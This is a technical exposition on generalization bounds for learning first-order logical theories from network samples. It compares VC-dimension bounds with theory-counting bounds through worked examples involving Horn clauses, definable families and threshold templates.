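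A fixed population is also a limitation, because people join real social networks and friendships end. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Graph Convolutional Networks on Inductive Node Classification* (Tang and Liu, 2025) studies neural networks that predict a label for a person who joins after training. It gives conditions under which the gap shrinks to zero as the social network grows. One version assumes that the data come from a random process whose dependence on its past decays exponentially fast. Two-layer neural networks also require stronger assumptions about the shape of the graph. Uniform sampling from a fixed population avoids such assumptions but doesn't cover newcomers.

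### The cases left open in 2018

Kuželka and colleagues left three extensions for future work: theories that never fail in the sample, data with low noise, and PAC-Bayes bounds.

Lemma 1 makes the first of these fairly easy. A theory that holds in every fragment of the sample also holds in every fragment of any list drawn from it. A theory with a low true probability can therefore hold throughout the sample only if it also holds throughout the list, which is equivalent to m independent draws. So the result of Blumer and colleagues for rules without mistakes carries over, with m as the number of examples. For a class with d = 4, their guarantee requires 2,248 examples, which means 4,496 people when each fragment contains two.

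In *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications*, Yang (2026) proves a bound of this type directly for sampling without replacement, but only for single cases. The bound applies when some rule in the class makes no mistakes and at least as many cases lie outside the sample as in it. A rule that fits all m sampled cases then has an error rate on the others that is at most proportional to d ln(em/d)/m, apart from a term for the confidence level. As with the earlier limit for theories that never fail, doubling the data roughly halves the bound.

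PAC-Bayes bounds for pairs already exist when the individuals are independent. *Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling* (Zhou, Lei and Kabán, 2025) traces them to a 2010 paper by Ralaivola and colleagues and proves new ones for algorithms that train on randomly selected pairs. For a uniform sample from a fixed network, a standard PAC-Bayes proof needs an upper bound on the expected exponential of each fixed theory's error. Ai and colleagues prove such an upper bound, so a PAC-Bayes bound should follow, although they do not state one.

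Low noise seems to be the hardest of the three. Roughly, it means that any rule almost as good as the best one makes nearly the same mistakes, so the learner is less likely to misjudge by chance which is better. Clémençon and colleagues proved faster rates under such a condition for pairs of independent individuals. Using all the pairs reduces the variance of the estimates, which helps in that proof but not in their basic bound. Neither Yang nor Ai and colleagues extend this to choosing among theories on fragments of a network. Yang's results are for single cases, and those of Ai and colleagues are for one theory at a time.

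## How large is the VC dimension of a class of first-order theories?

The bounds for fragments contain d, so a learner must find d, or an upper bound on it, to use them. Kuželka and colleagues define d for sentences that are true or false of a whole fragment. Logicians have mostly studied another kind of class, in which a single formula picks out individuals in one large structure. For example, "x is a friend of y" picks out alice's friends if y is alice and bob's friends if y is bob. The value of d depends on the language and on k for sentences about fragments, but on the structure for a formula that picks out individuals.

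### All theories about small fragments

Suppose the language has one relation, "follows", as on a social network, together with the equality sign and no names for individuals. Four yes-or-no facts describe a pair of people completely: whether each follows the other, and whether each follows themselves. This gives 2⁴ = 16 descriptions. Swapping the two people leaves four descriptions unchanged and groups the other twelve into six pairs, so there are 4 + 6 = 10 types of unordered pair.

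If a sentence without names holds in one pair, it holds in every pair of the same type, because those pairs differ only in who the people are. For every type, some sentence holds in that type alone, such as "there are two different people, the first follows the second, the second does not follow the first, and neither follows themselves". The learner can join such sentences with "or" to write a theory that holds in any chosen set of types and no others. The class of all theories therefore shatters a set that contains one pair of each type. It shatters no larger set, because a larger set would contain two pairs of the same type, so the VC dimension d is the number of types.

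| People in a fragment (k) | Yes-or-no facts | Descriptions | Types, and so d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 512 | 104 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 3,044 |
| 5 | 25 | 33,554,432 | 291,968 |

We calculate the last column using Burnside's lemma. For each way of rearranging the k individuals, we count the descriptions that stay the same, and the average of these counts is the number of types. Three individuals have six rearrangements. Leaving all three in place preserves all 512 descriptions, each of the three swaps preserves 32, and each of the two rotations preserves 8. The average is (512 + 96 + 16)/6 = 104.

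The language has infinitely many sentences, but at k = 2 they express only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories that differ on some pair. So no class of theories in this language can have a d above 10 for pairs, however long its sentences are. At k = 3 the number of different theories is 2¹⁰⁴, or about 2 × 10³¹. For the class of all theories, d equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different theories in both cases, which is the largest value it can have. Using VC dimension for this class therefore has no advantage over counting theories, provided that the learner counts theories that agree on every fragment as one.

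The number of types also grows quickly with the vocabulary. Adding the property "smokes" raises the number of types for pairs from 10 to 36. If the data instead record 30 yes-or-no properties and no relations, there are 2³⁰ types for individual people, so d is more than a billion and the error bound is vacuous for any realistic sample.

The VC dimension d also depends on whether the language has equality and names. If "smokes" is the only predicate, groups of ten people come in 11 types, one for each possible number of smokers. Without the equality sign, sentences cannot be used to count people. They can distinguish only groups where everyone smokes, groups where nobody does and mixed groups, so d falls from 11 to 3. Names raise d. If the learner can name all N people in the population, a theory can list exactly the pairs in which it holds, so the class shatters all N(N − 1)/2 pairs.

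Allowing theories to use only "for all", and not "there is", does not reduce d. A sentence such as "no two different people follow each other" rules out some types, and a set of such sentences can rule out any types the learner chooses. To get a smaller d, the learner has to limit the number of sentences or their form.

### Horn theories

Khardon (1998), in *Learning Function-Free Horn Expressions*, calculated d for a widely used form of rule. A Horn clause has a list of conditions and at most one conclusion, and it applies to everyone. "Anyone with a smoker for a friend smokes" is a Horn clause with two conditions, that x is a friend of y and that y smokes, and the conclusion that x smokes. Khardon's theories consist of at most c such clauses, each with at most k variables and without names or equality. The language has |P| predicates, each with a places. If |P| is at least 2(k + 1 + log₂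 c), then d is of the order of

c × |P| × kᵃ

which means that it lies between two fixed multiples of this number.

The VC dimension d of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of theories in it, so counting theories gives an upper limit. There are kᵃ ways to fill a predicate's a places with k variables, so the learner can form at most |P|kᵃ simple claims, such as "x₁ is a friend of x₂". Each claim either is or isn't among a clause's conditions, which gives at most 2 to the power |P|kᵃ possible lists of conditions. The choice of conclusion adds very little to the logarithm, so for theories with c clauses, d is at most about c|P|kᵃ.

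For the lower limit, Khardon constructs a large set of structures that the class shatters. Each structure has k individuals, so the set is also a set of size-k fragments. An example of the construction for one clause uses eight pairs, each consisting of a doctor and a patient who don't smoke. The data record who knows whom and who trusts whom, including whether people know and trust themselves, so there are eight possible facts about each pair. Each pair lacks a different one of these facts and has the other seven.

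A single Horn clause can be false in any chosen subset of the eight pairs and true in the rest. For example, to make the clause false only in the pair where the doctor does not trust the patient and the pair where the patient does not know the doctor, we can use "if x is a doctor, y is a patient and the other six facts hold, then x smokes". Both chosen pairs meet all the conditions, but the doctor doesn't smoke, so the clause is false there. Each remaining pair lacks one of the six facts, so the conditions are not met and the clause is true.

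For theories with c clauses, Khardon makes c copies of every structure and numbers the copies in binary using log₂ c extra properties. Each clause includes a different copy's number among its conditions, so it can reject structures only from that copy. The clauses therefore work independently, and together they shatter c times as many structures as one clause does.

For example, suppose the fragments are pairs, the theories have up to eight clauses, and the language has 12 predicates. The construction uses six of the predicates as properties: two to tell the individuals apart, one for the false conclusion, and three to number the copies. The other six are relations, which provide 24 facts about a pair, so the class shatters 8 × 24 = 192 pairs. Counting the theories in this language shows that d is at most 329, so the true value is at least 58% of the counting bound.

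Khardon's clauses can be very long, and the proof relies on this, because a clause uses its list of conditions to store a separate yes or no for every fact. If each of the eight clauses can have at most three conditions, counting reduces the upper limit on d from 329 to 166. Here too, the learner finds a limit on d by counting theories, so the bound that counts theories directly would work from the same information. (Khardon's own purpose was to find out how many questions a learner must ask to identify an unknown theory exactly, for which d is a lower limit.)

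### Formulas that pick out individuals

For purely logical classes, VC dimension improves little on the bound from class size. It helps more when the learner keeps one formula fixed and varies only its parameters. Grohe and Ritzert (2017), in *Learning first-order definable concepts over structures of small degree*, give an example with a directed graph in which some vertices are red. The formula is "x is red, or is y₁, or has an edge to y₁, and no path of two edges leads from y₂ to x". The learner sees whether each of four vertices should satisfy the formula, and looks for vertices y₁ and y₂ that give the right answers. Each choice of y₁ and y₂ gives a set of vertices that satisfy the formula. Benedikt and Mansutti call the collection of all such sets for one formula a definable family.

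In a structure with N individuals, a formula with p parameters defines at most Nᵖ different sets, so its VC dimension d is at most p × log₂ N. For "x is a friend of y" on a network of a billion people, d is at most 29. Although d is finite in every finite structure, it may keep growing as structures get larger. A formula has bounded VC dimension on a class of structures if a single number limits d for all of them.

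Grohe and Turán show that even the formula "x is adjacent to y" can have unbounded VC dimension. Their graph has n vertices plus one new vertex for every subset of these, adjacent to exactly the vertices in that subset. For n = 3, the original vertices could be alice, bob and eve, and the new ones eight more people, one of whom is friends with nobody, one with alice only, one with alice and bob, and so on. We can pick out any group from the original three by choosing the right one of the eight as y. The construction works for any n, but shattering n people takes 2ⁿ others, so shattering 20 people takes more than a million.

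Such a network is impossible if nobody can have many friends. Suppose "x is a friend of y" shatters d people. Each of them belongs to half of the 2ᵈ subsets, and each subset requires a different y, so each of the d people has at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ friends. So d is at most 7 in the network of a million people with a hundred friends each.

A network with many friendships can also have a small d if the friendships follow a simple pattern. In the population divided into separate circles of 1,000 mutual friends, each person has 999 friends, yet d is only 2. The formula can pick out either one of two people in the same circle by using the other as y, because nobody is their own friend. It cannot pick out exactly one of three people in a circle, because every y from that circle is friends with at least two of them.

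### Networks on which d stays bounded

More complicated formulas can depend on friends of friends and on people further away. A person's neighbourhood is everyone within some fixed number of steps of them. Grohe and Turán's main result for first-order logic is that if formulas have bounded VC dimension on the neighbourhoods in a class of networks, they also have bounded VC dimension on the networks themselves.

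The proof relies on first-order logic being local. If two people are both far from all of the parameters and have surroundings of the same kind, a formula with limited nesting of quantifiers is either true of both or false of both. Such a formula can distinguish only finitely many kinds of surroundings.

Suppose a formula with p parameters shatters a large set of people who are all far apart. If the set is large enough, 2p + 2 of its members have surroundings of the same kind. Some choice of parameters makes the formula true of exactly p + 1 of them and false of the other p + 1. Each parameter is close to at most one of these people because they are far apart, so each half includes someone far from every parameter. The formula must be true of one of these two people and false of the other, which is impossible because their surroundings are of the same kind and both are far from every parameter.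 So a shattered set cannot have many members who are far from one another, and a large one must have many members within one neighbourhood, which the assumption about neighbourhoods rules out.

Therefore, every first-order formula has bounded VC dimension on networks of bounded local clique-width. Clique-width is the number of labels needed to build a network in steps, where a step can combine two parts, change a label, or connect everyone with one label to everyone with another. The circles of friends need only two labels, however large they are. "Local" means the limit on labels applies to neighbourhoods of each radius, not to the whole network. Networks where nobody has more than a fixed number of friends meet this condition, and so do planar graphs, which can be drawn on paper without crossing lines.

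The result depends on the logic as well as on the network. Monadic second-order logic adds quantifiers over sets of individuals, as in "there is a group of people such that …". Grohe and Turán prove that its formulas have bounded VC dimension if the clique-width of the whole network is bounded, but they find a formula whose VC dimension grows without limit on square grids. The formula describes a set of points that encodes each row's number in binary, and uses the rows to pick out patterns of columns. On a grid with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, its VC dimension is at least 10. First-order formulas, however, have bounded VC dimension on grids, because no point has more than four neighbours.

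Adler and Adler later extended the result for first-order logic to all nowhere dense classes of graphs. *On the VC Dimension of First-Order Logic with Counting and Weight Aggregation* (van Bergerem and Schweikardt, 2025) defines a class as nowhere dense if, for every r, there is a limit on how many points can all be adjacent to one another after groups of vertices in a graph from the class are each merged into a single point. The groups must be connected and must not overlap, and each must have a central vertex at most r steps from every other vertex in the group. Trees, planar graphs and graphs whose vertices have a limited number of neighbours all qualify. The circles of friends do not if they can be arbitrarily large, although their clique-width is small. If deleting vertices or edges from a graph in the class always gives another graph in the class, then being nowhere dense is also necessary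 for all first-order formulas to have bounded VC dimension.

A learner with one network needs a number for the error bound, but Adler and Adler's proof shows only that a limit exists. Pilipczuk, Siebertz and Toruńczyk found a proof for graphs from which the limit can in principle be computed, and Lange and Schweikardt (2026), in *Complexity of Clique-Guarded First-Order Logic with Counting*, did the same for structures with relations of any number of places. A computable limit can still be large. In Grohe and Turán's proof, it depends on how many kinds of surroundings a formula can distinguish, which grows enormously as quantifiers are nested more deeply. For a simple formula like the one about friends, a direct argument is far more useful to the learner.

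### Formulas that count

First-order logic can express "x has at least three friends who smoke" but not "most of x's friends smoke", because the second statement compares two numbers that can be arbitrarily large. Van Bergerem and Schweikardt study a logic that allows such comparisons as long as they concern a single individual. They prove that its formulas still have bounded VC dimension on nowhere dense classes. The same holds if the formulas add up weights instead of counting people, for example to compare how much money x has lent and borrowed.

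They also limit the number of patterns directly. On w individuals, a formula with p parameters produces at most C × w^(p + η) patterns, where η can be any positive number and C depends on η, the formula and the class of networks. The proof of the error bound uses d only to limit the number of patterns, so for large samples the bound depends roughly on the number of parameters, even if d is larger.

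If a formula can compare numbers that belong to two different individuals, d can be unbounded even on trees with three levels below the root. Suppose a company's organisation chart has three department heads, with one, two and three direct reports. For each subset of the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the chart also has a director whose managers have exactly those numbers of direct reports. The formula "y has a direct report with as many direct reports as x" then picks out any subset of the department heads, depending on which director is y. With more department heads and enough directors, d can be as large as we like. The argument from locality fails because the formula compares the numbers of people who are far apart in the chart, even though the chart is a very simple network.

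Lange and Schweikardt find that formulas comparing individuals' numbers have bounded VC dimension on nowhere dense classes if all the individuals compared are directly connected to one another. For example, "x and y are friends, and x has more friends than y" meets this condition. If a formula can also compare two people who only have a friend in common, the VC dimension becomes unbounded, even on trees with coloured vertices and two levels below the root.

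### Templates with real-valued thresholds

So far the parameters have been people, but they can also be numbers. The theories are then again true or false of a whole fragment. Suppose the data include everyone's age and where they live, and consider the template "friends who are less than t years apart in age live less than s kilometres from each other". Each choice of t and s gives a different theory, so the template gives infinitely many theories.

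Once k is fixed, we can rewrite the template as a formula about numbers. For a pair of people, let a₁ and a₂ be their ages, let (u₁, v₁) and (u₂, v₂) be the positions of their homes on a map, and let f be 1 if they are friends and 0 if not. The theory holds in the pair if

f = 0 ∨ a₁ − a₂ ≥ t ∨ a₂ − a₁ ≥ t ∨ (u₁ − u₂)² + (v₁ − v₂)² < s²

where ∨ means "or". In a larger fragment, "for all" ranges over a fixed number of people, so the theory becomes a list of such conditions, one for each pair, joined by "and". The quantifiers over people disappear. What remains is a definable family over the real numbers, in which the fragment's data are the case and the thresholds t and s are the parameters.

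Benedikt and Mansutti point out that every formula about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order has finite VC dimension, even if it has quantifiers over real numbers. Every template of this kind therefore has a finite d for each k, although it stands for infinitely many theories. Formulas about whole numbers with addition and order also have finite VC dimension, but some formulas do not if we also allow multiplication. For example, "x divides y" shatters every finite set of primes, because the product of the chosen primes is divisible by each of them and by none of the others.

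### A formula for d

Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, turned this into a number. Suppose a formula has p real-valued parameters and combines b different polynomial equations and inequalities, of degree at most g, with "and", "or" and "not". Then

d ≤ 2p × log₂(8e × g × b)

The number of parameters matters most, since the number of inequalities and their degree are inside the logarithm.

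To prove the bound, suppose the formula shatters v cases. Inserting the data of each case into the formula leaves at most bv polynomials in which only the parameters are unknown. Whether the formula holds in a case depends only on which of these polynomials are positive, negative or zero. With one parameter, the number of sign combinations is limited because a polynomial of degree g that is not zero everywhere is zero at no more than g points. All the polynomials together therefore divide the line at no more than gbv points, and no sign changes between these points. For p parameters, a theorem by Hugh Warren implies that there are at most (8e × gbv/p)ᵖ combinations. Shattering v cases takes 2ᵛ combinations, so 2ᵛ can be no larger than this limit. Since 2ᵛ outgrows any fixed power of v, solving the inequality for v gives the bound.

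The template about friends has p = 2 parameters and b = 4 conditions of degree at most g = 2, so d is at most 29 (4 × log₂(174) ≈ 29.8). For fragments of ten people, the formula contains 180 conditions instead of four, but the limit only rises to 51. If the computer stores t and s in 64 bits each, counting the theories gives a limit of 128 in both cases. Goldberg and Jerrum call this kind of limit "unenlightening" because it depends on how the computer represents numbers and not on the class.

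For pairs, the true value of d is only 2. The theory can fail only for friends, and it fails if their ages are less than t apart and their homes are at least s apart. For example, one pair of friends might be one year apart in age and live 1 kilometre apart, while another is three years and 3 kilometres apart. The theory with t = 2 and s = 0.5 fails only for the first pair, and the theory with t = 4 and s = 2 fails only for the second. It fails for both with t = 4 and s = 0.5, and for neither with t = 0. Among any three pairs of friends, if the theory fails for the pair with the largest age difference and the pair whose homes are closest together, it fails for all three, so the class cannot shatter three pairs.

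The general limit is thus almost fifteen times too large here. Goldberg and Jerrum show that no general limit can be much smaller, because for any number of parameters and conditions, and any degree of at least 2, some formula has a d within a constant factor of this one. These formulas encode many patterns in their own text. For example, "x was born 3, 5, 6 or 7 years after the year y" has only one parameter. Take three people born in 2001, 2002 and 2003. As y goes from 1994 to 2001, the formula produces all eight patterns of true and false for them, so d is at least 3. By contrast, "x was born after the year y" has d = 1. To find a limit smaller than the general one, the learner has to use something particular about the template, as we did with the age differences and distances.

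A template can also be a computer program that adds, subtracts, multiplies, divides and compares real numbers. If it always finishes within T steps, the VC dimension is at most 2p × (2T + log₂(8e)), by Goldberg and Jerrum's argument. With two thresholds and 100 steps, it is at most 817. The result also covers theories represented by some types of neural network.

The theorem requires exact arithmetic, though. It fails if the program can round any number down to a whole number in one step, because the program can then read off the digits of a parameter one by one. The sine function causes a similar problem. Real computers round the results of most calculations, so for complicated templates a careful learner may have to rely on the bound from the number of bits, which limits d to 64 per parameter whatever the program does.

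### Choosing among several templates

A learner often tries several templates and keeps the one that fits best. The hypothesis class then has to contain the theories from all of them, and its d can be larger than that of any single template. Grohe and Turán note that pooling finitely many classes with finite VC dimension always gives a class with finite VC dimension. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove an explicit version. If M classes each have a VC dimension of at most d, the VC dimension of the pooled class is less than

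4d + 10 ln M

The VC dimension grows at most logarithmically with the number of classes pooled. A pool of M classes can produce only the patterns that its member classes produce, so it has at most M times as many patterns as the largest number from any one class, whereas each additional case doubles the number needed for shattering.

For 1,000 templates that each have d = 2, the formula gives a limit of 77. Applying the Sauer–Shelah lemma directly gives a tighter limit. On 17 cases, each template produces at most 154 patterns, so the pooled class produces at most 154,000, which is more than the 2¹⁷ = 131,072 needed to shatter them. On 18 cases, it produces at most 172,000, which is fewer than the 262,144 needed. The pooled class therefore has a d of at most 17. For a million templates, the same calculation gives 28.

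Aaronson and colleagues apply their result to rules that depend on only a few of many features, where the learner also has to find out which features matter. For example, suppose the data contain 30 measurements for each person, and the learner looks for a rectangle in any two of them, like the rule for "medium build". There are 435 pairs of measurements, and the rectangles for each pair have d = 4. The direct calculation gives a d of at most 21 for the pooled class.

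Some increase of this kind is unavoidable. A class with a single theory has d = 0, but the union of 1,024 such classes can shatter ten cases if their theories produce all 1,024 possible patterns on those cases.

Choosing one of several templates gives a much smaller bound on the VC dimension d than using them all in the same theory. When a theory consists of ten sentences, each from a different template, its pattern depends on the patterns of all ten, so the numbers of patterns multiply instead of adding. If each template has d = 2, choosing one of the ten gives a d of at most 8, while the same method gives a bound of 130 for theories that combine a sentence from every template.

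The result does not extend to infinitely many classes. Aaronson and colleagues give an example in which each class contains one rule. The rule multiplies each of a person's measurements by a fixed weight, adds up the results, rounds the total down to a whole number and holds if this number is odd. For each class, d is 0, but the class containing the rules for all possible weights has infinite VC dimension, even if the squares of the weights must add up to 1.

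The VC dimension can also be infinite when the learner sets no limit on the length of a template. Suppose each theory is made of separate age ranges. If the learner decides beforehand to use at most ten ranges, the class has d = 20. A learner who adds ranges until the theory fits the data is choosing from a class with infinite VC dimension. To keep the number of ranges open, the learner can divide δ unequally among the classes with one range, two ranges and so on, as the Occam's razor bound does with single theories. Each class then has its own finite d and its own error bound, which gets wider as the number of ranges increases.

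## Which bound is tighter on the same data?

For most classes that fit on a computer, counting the theories gives a smaller margin than using the VC dimension, often by a lot, with the constants that Kuželka and colleagues prove. The clearest exception is an infinite class, for which counting gives no margin. This result contradicts the paper's claim to obtain "in many cases, tighter bounds" with the VC dimension, which it presents partly as an improvement on the group's earlier bounds from counting theories. The paper does not work out an example.

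Take the theories "everyone in the fragment earns more than c", with 1,000 people, fragments of two (so m = 500) and 95% confidence. If the computer stores c in 64 bits, the counting bound is 0.22. The VC dimension is 1, as for the age theories, and Theorem 2 gives 0.49. Theorem 1 gives 0.36, but this limits the average of the largest gap over all samples, so we should not compare it with a 95% margin. The counting argument has an average version too:

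average largest gap ≤ √( ln(2|H|) / (2m) )

To prove it, we use a step from Kuželka and colleagues' proof for a fixed theory. For any positive λ, the expected value of exp(λ × error) is at most exp(λ²/(8m)), whether "error" means the score minus the true probability or the reverse. Summing over both directions and all |H| theories shows that the expected value of exp(λ × largest gap) is at most 2|H| exp(λ²/(8m)). Taking logarithms, dividing by λ and choosing the best λ gives the formula. For 64 bits it comes to 0.21, so counting gives the smaller figure both on average and at 95% confidence.

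### How small the margin could be

Both figures are far too large for this class. Everyone in a fragment earns more than c exactly when the lowest income in the fragment is above c. Plotted against c, the theories' scores therefore show how the lowest incomes are distributed in the sample, and their true probabilities show how the lowest incomes are distributed in the population. The largest gap between score and probability over the class is the largest vertical distance between the two curves.

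Statisticians have a theorem about exactly this distance. If the fragments are independent, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with a constant due to Pascal Massart, says that

P(largest gap over all real c ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

The right-hand side is the same as for one theory fixed in advance, even though the bound covers infinitely many theories at once. Solving for ε gives a margin of 0.061 for m = 500. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) solves for ε in the same way to draw a band around an observed distribution.

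Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, recounts that Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved a bound of this kind in 1956, that Birnbaum and McCarty conjectured the best constant in 1958, and that Massart confirmed it in 1990, apart from a mild restriction that Reeve's proof removes. Reeve's proof moves c down from the highest income to the lowest instead of adding up the risks of separate theories. If we know how many sampled fragments have a lowest income of at most c, then the number that also fall below some smaller value behaves like the number of heads in a series of independent coin tosses. Reeve uses this to construct a quantity that starts at 1, grows when the sample curve rises too far above the population curve, and otherwise behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and cannot go into debt has a chance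 of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ, and this single limit covers every value of c.

Choosing c from the data can still make the gap larger. For a single theory with a true probability of 1/2, the gap is below about 0.044 on 95% of samples. The largest gap over all c is below about 0.06 on 95% of samples when incomes vary continuously. The bound of 0.061 is therefore somewhat loose for one theory and almost exact for the whole class.

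The counting bound gives a margin 3.6 times as large as 0.061, and Theorem 2 gives one eight times as large. Reducing the margin to 0.061 would take about 13,000 people with the counting bound and about 84,000 with Theorem 2. The counting bound is loose here because neighbouring thresholds fail on nearly the same samples. Theorem 2 counts patterns, of which there are far fewer than 2⁶⁴, but its exponent is only mε²/8, compared with 2mε² in the fixed-theory bound. Changing the exponent alone to 2mε² would reduce Theorem 2's margin to about 0.12. That is still twice 0.061 because of the sum over patterns and the step that extends the bound from single lists of fragments to the full score.

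The comparison holds whether or not the fragments are independent. Each list of fragments in the proof of Theorems 1 and 2 is equivalent to m independent draws, so the sharper inequality can replace the VC inequality. For the score over all 499,500 pairs, this lowers the bound on the average largest gap from 0.36 (Theorem 1) to 0.040, and the 95% margin from 0.49 (Theorem 2) to 0.076.

Reeve also proves narrower margins for part of the range. When the fragments are independent, the gap is below 0.013 with 95% confidence for all the income theories that hold in at least 99% of the population's fragments. But these results rely on the theories forming a single ordered series, which most classes of theories don't.

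### Where the two formulas cross

Theorem 1 gives a smaller average than counting if 8d ln(2em/d)/m is less than ln(2|H|)/(2m), which means that

ln(2|H|) > 16d ln(2em/d)

The factor of 16 is the ratio of the exponents 2mε² and mε²/8. For d = 1 and m = 500, the right-hand side is about 126.5, so the class size must be more than about 182 bits for the VC bound to be tighter. At 95% confidence, with Theorem 2 in place of Theorem 1, it must be more than about 339 bits.

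More data raises the number of bits per dimension a class needs before Theorem 1 gives a tighter bound than counting, because ln(2em/d) grows with the sample while ln|H| stays the same. The number is 182 with 1,000 people and 341 with a million. Less data lowers it, but with too little data Theorem 1 is vacuous because its bound is 1 or more. Theorem 1 can be both below 1 and tighter than counting only if the class has at least 125 bits per dimension, whatever the sample size, so a class with one 64-bit constant per dimension never has enough.

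For example, a theory can set thresholds on p attributes, such as "everyone in the fragment earns more than c₁, is more than c₂ years old and has worked for more than c₃ years". By the argument for rectangles, the class of such theories has VC dimension p, because each attribute has one limit instead of two. For this class, Theorem 1 is vacuous from p = 12 upwards and Theorem 2 from p = 10, while the count still gives a margin below 1 at p = 22.

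A class can reach 182 bits if it uses several constants where one would do. Suppose the theory is "everyone earns more than r + f + t", where the constants stand for the costs of rent, food and transport. The three constants take 192 bits, but d is still 1, so Theorem 1 gives a slightly tighter bound than counting does, 0.36 compared with 0.37. Theorem 1 loses this advantage if the costs are whole numbers of cents and the learner notices that only the total matters. The learner can then count totals instead, which brings the counting bound back down to about 0.22.

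The table also includes the class of all first-order theories about one relation, such as "follows", in a sample of 1,000 people. This class's VC dimension is the number of fragment types.

| Hypothesis class | d | Bits | Count, average | Theorem 1, average | Count, 95% | Theorem 2, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 64-bit | 1 | 64 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| One threshold, any real number | 1 | infinite | no bound | 0.36 | no bound | 0.49 |
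| Sum of three 64-bit constants | 1 | 192 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 11 thresholds, 64-bit | 11 | 704 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.70 | vacuous |
| 12 thresholds, 64-bit | 12 | 768 | 0.73 | vacuous | 0.73 | vacuous |
| 23 thresholds, 64-bit | 23 | 1,472 | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous |
| All theories, pairs | 10 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.10 | vacuous |
| All theories, groups of three | 104 | 104 | 0.33 | vacuous | 0.34 | vacuous |
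| All theories, groups of four | 3,044 | 3,044 | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous |

For the purely logical classes, d equals the number of bits, so the VC bounds cannot be smaller than the counting bounds. Part of the problem is that the limit (2em/d)ᵈ on the number of patterns is too loose. For pairs it allows about 2 × 10²⁴ patterns, but the class contains only 1,024 different theories, so it can produce at most 1,024. Seldin avoids this loss by stating the VC bound with the growth function itself. With 1,024 patterns in place of the limit, Theorem 2 gives 0.47 instead of a vacuous result, still more than four times the counting bound. For groups of four, d is so large compared with m that the logarithm in Theorem 1 is negative and the formula no longer makes sense. The class could then produce every pattern on the two samples of 250 fragments in the VC proof, so the argument gives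 no useful bound.

### Infinite classes

If c can be any real number, the counting formula has no finite value, but Theorem 1 still gives 0.36. Kuželka and colleagues had this case most in mind, and their theorems give a finite bound here, which the earlier ones could not.

Even so, a learner who knows d can often get a tighter bound by counting. As with the age theories, it is enough to count the patterns on the whole population, and the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits their number. Because these patterns do not depend on the sample, the proof needs no imaginary second sample and keeps the strong exponent.

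The counting bound again requires only a generous upper limit on the size of the population. Eight billion people form about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ pairs, so a class with d = 1 has at most about that many patterns, even if it contains infinitely many theories. The counting bound is then 0.22 at 95% confidence. For d = 10, the counting bound is 0.66, while Theorem 1 gives an average of 0.95 and Theorem 2 is vacuous. For pairs and d = 1, Theorem 1 would give the smaller average only if the population could have more than 10²⁷ members.

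Larger fragments change the result, because the number of possible fragments grows very quickly with k. For d = 1 and the same eight billion people, counting patterns on the population gives a smaller average than Theorem 1 for groups of up to five, but a larger one for groups of six or more. For groups of ten, Theorem 1 gives 0.71, while counting gives a vacuous bound. So Theorem 1 is most useful for an infinite class with a small VC dimension, when the fragments are fairly large or the learner cannot limit the size of the population.

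### Removing the logarithm

If Theorem 1 had no logarithm, it would limit the average gap to a constant times √(d/m), and the crossover would stop rising as the sample grows. How much this would help depends on the constant.

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (2026) derives one. Its proof gives each case a random plus or minus sign and measures how closely the best-matching theory can follow the signs. The average is below 35√(d/m), and a standard argument doubles this to bound the largest gap. For d = 1 and m = 500, the result is 3.1. The bound falls below 1 only at about 4,900 independent fragments, where Theorem 1 already gives 0.13. It would be tighter than Theorem 1 only with more than 10²⁶⁴ fragments per dimension. It would be tighter than the counting bound for classes with more than about 14,000 bits per dimension.

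*Fully explicit large deviation inequalities for empirical processes* (2015) gives an earlier explicit bound of 121√(d/m) + 58,000d/m. For d = 1, this bound falls below 1 only after about 95,000 fragments, while Theorem 1 gives 0.033 for the same number.

### Sharper constants

Improving the constants while keeping the logarithm helps much more. In *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis bounds*, Catoni changes the classical proof by letting the imaginary second sample be many times larger than the first, which brings a theory's score on it closer to the true probability. The new proof also accounts better for how much a score varies, which makes a large difference when the error rate is not small.

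Catoni's running example has 1,000 independent cases, a class with d = 10 and a rule that makes mistakes on 20% of the sample. At 99% confidence, Vapnik's upper limit on the true error rate is more than 61%, which is worse than guessing. With the better treatment of variation and a second sample of the same size, the limit falls to 46%. With a second sample 19 times as large, it falls to 42.6%, which reduces Vapnik's margin above the observed 20% by almost half.

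The effect is even larger for the income theories. For 500 independent fragments and d = 1, Catoni's formula gives a 95% margin of about 0.13, using a second sample about 30 times as large as the first. The average largest gap on a network sample cannot exceed the average for one list of independent fragments, so Theorem 1's limit of 0.36 also falls to about 0.13. The crossover drops from about 182 bits to about 22, so a single 64-bit constant is more than enough to make the VC bound tighter. With 12 thresholds, Theorem 1 is vacuous, but Catoni's formula gives 0.33 for independent fragments, compared with 0.73 from the 64-bit count.

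With these constants, the 2018 claim would be right for theories with numerical thresholds but still wrong for the class of all theories about pairs, where Catoni's formula gives 0.31 and counting gives 0.10.

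## What can be done when both bounds are vacuous?

A learner can still get a small margin by testing the theory on people whose data were not used to choose it. The learner can divide the 1,000 people at random into two halves, choose a theory using one half and compute its score on the other. The theory can then be treated as fixed in advance, because the choice did not depend on the test half. With fragments of two, the 500 people in the test half give m = 250, so the margin is 0.086 at 95% confidence. This holds however many theories the class contains, even if its VC dimension is infinite. If the learner narrows the class to 20 theories and tests them all, the margin rises to 0.12 because the union bound then has 20 terms.

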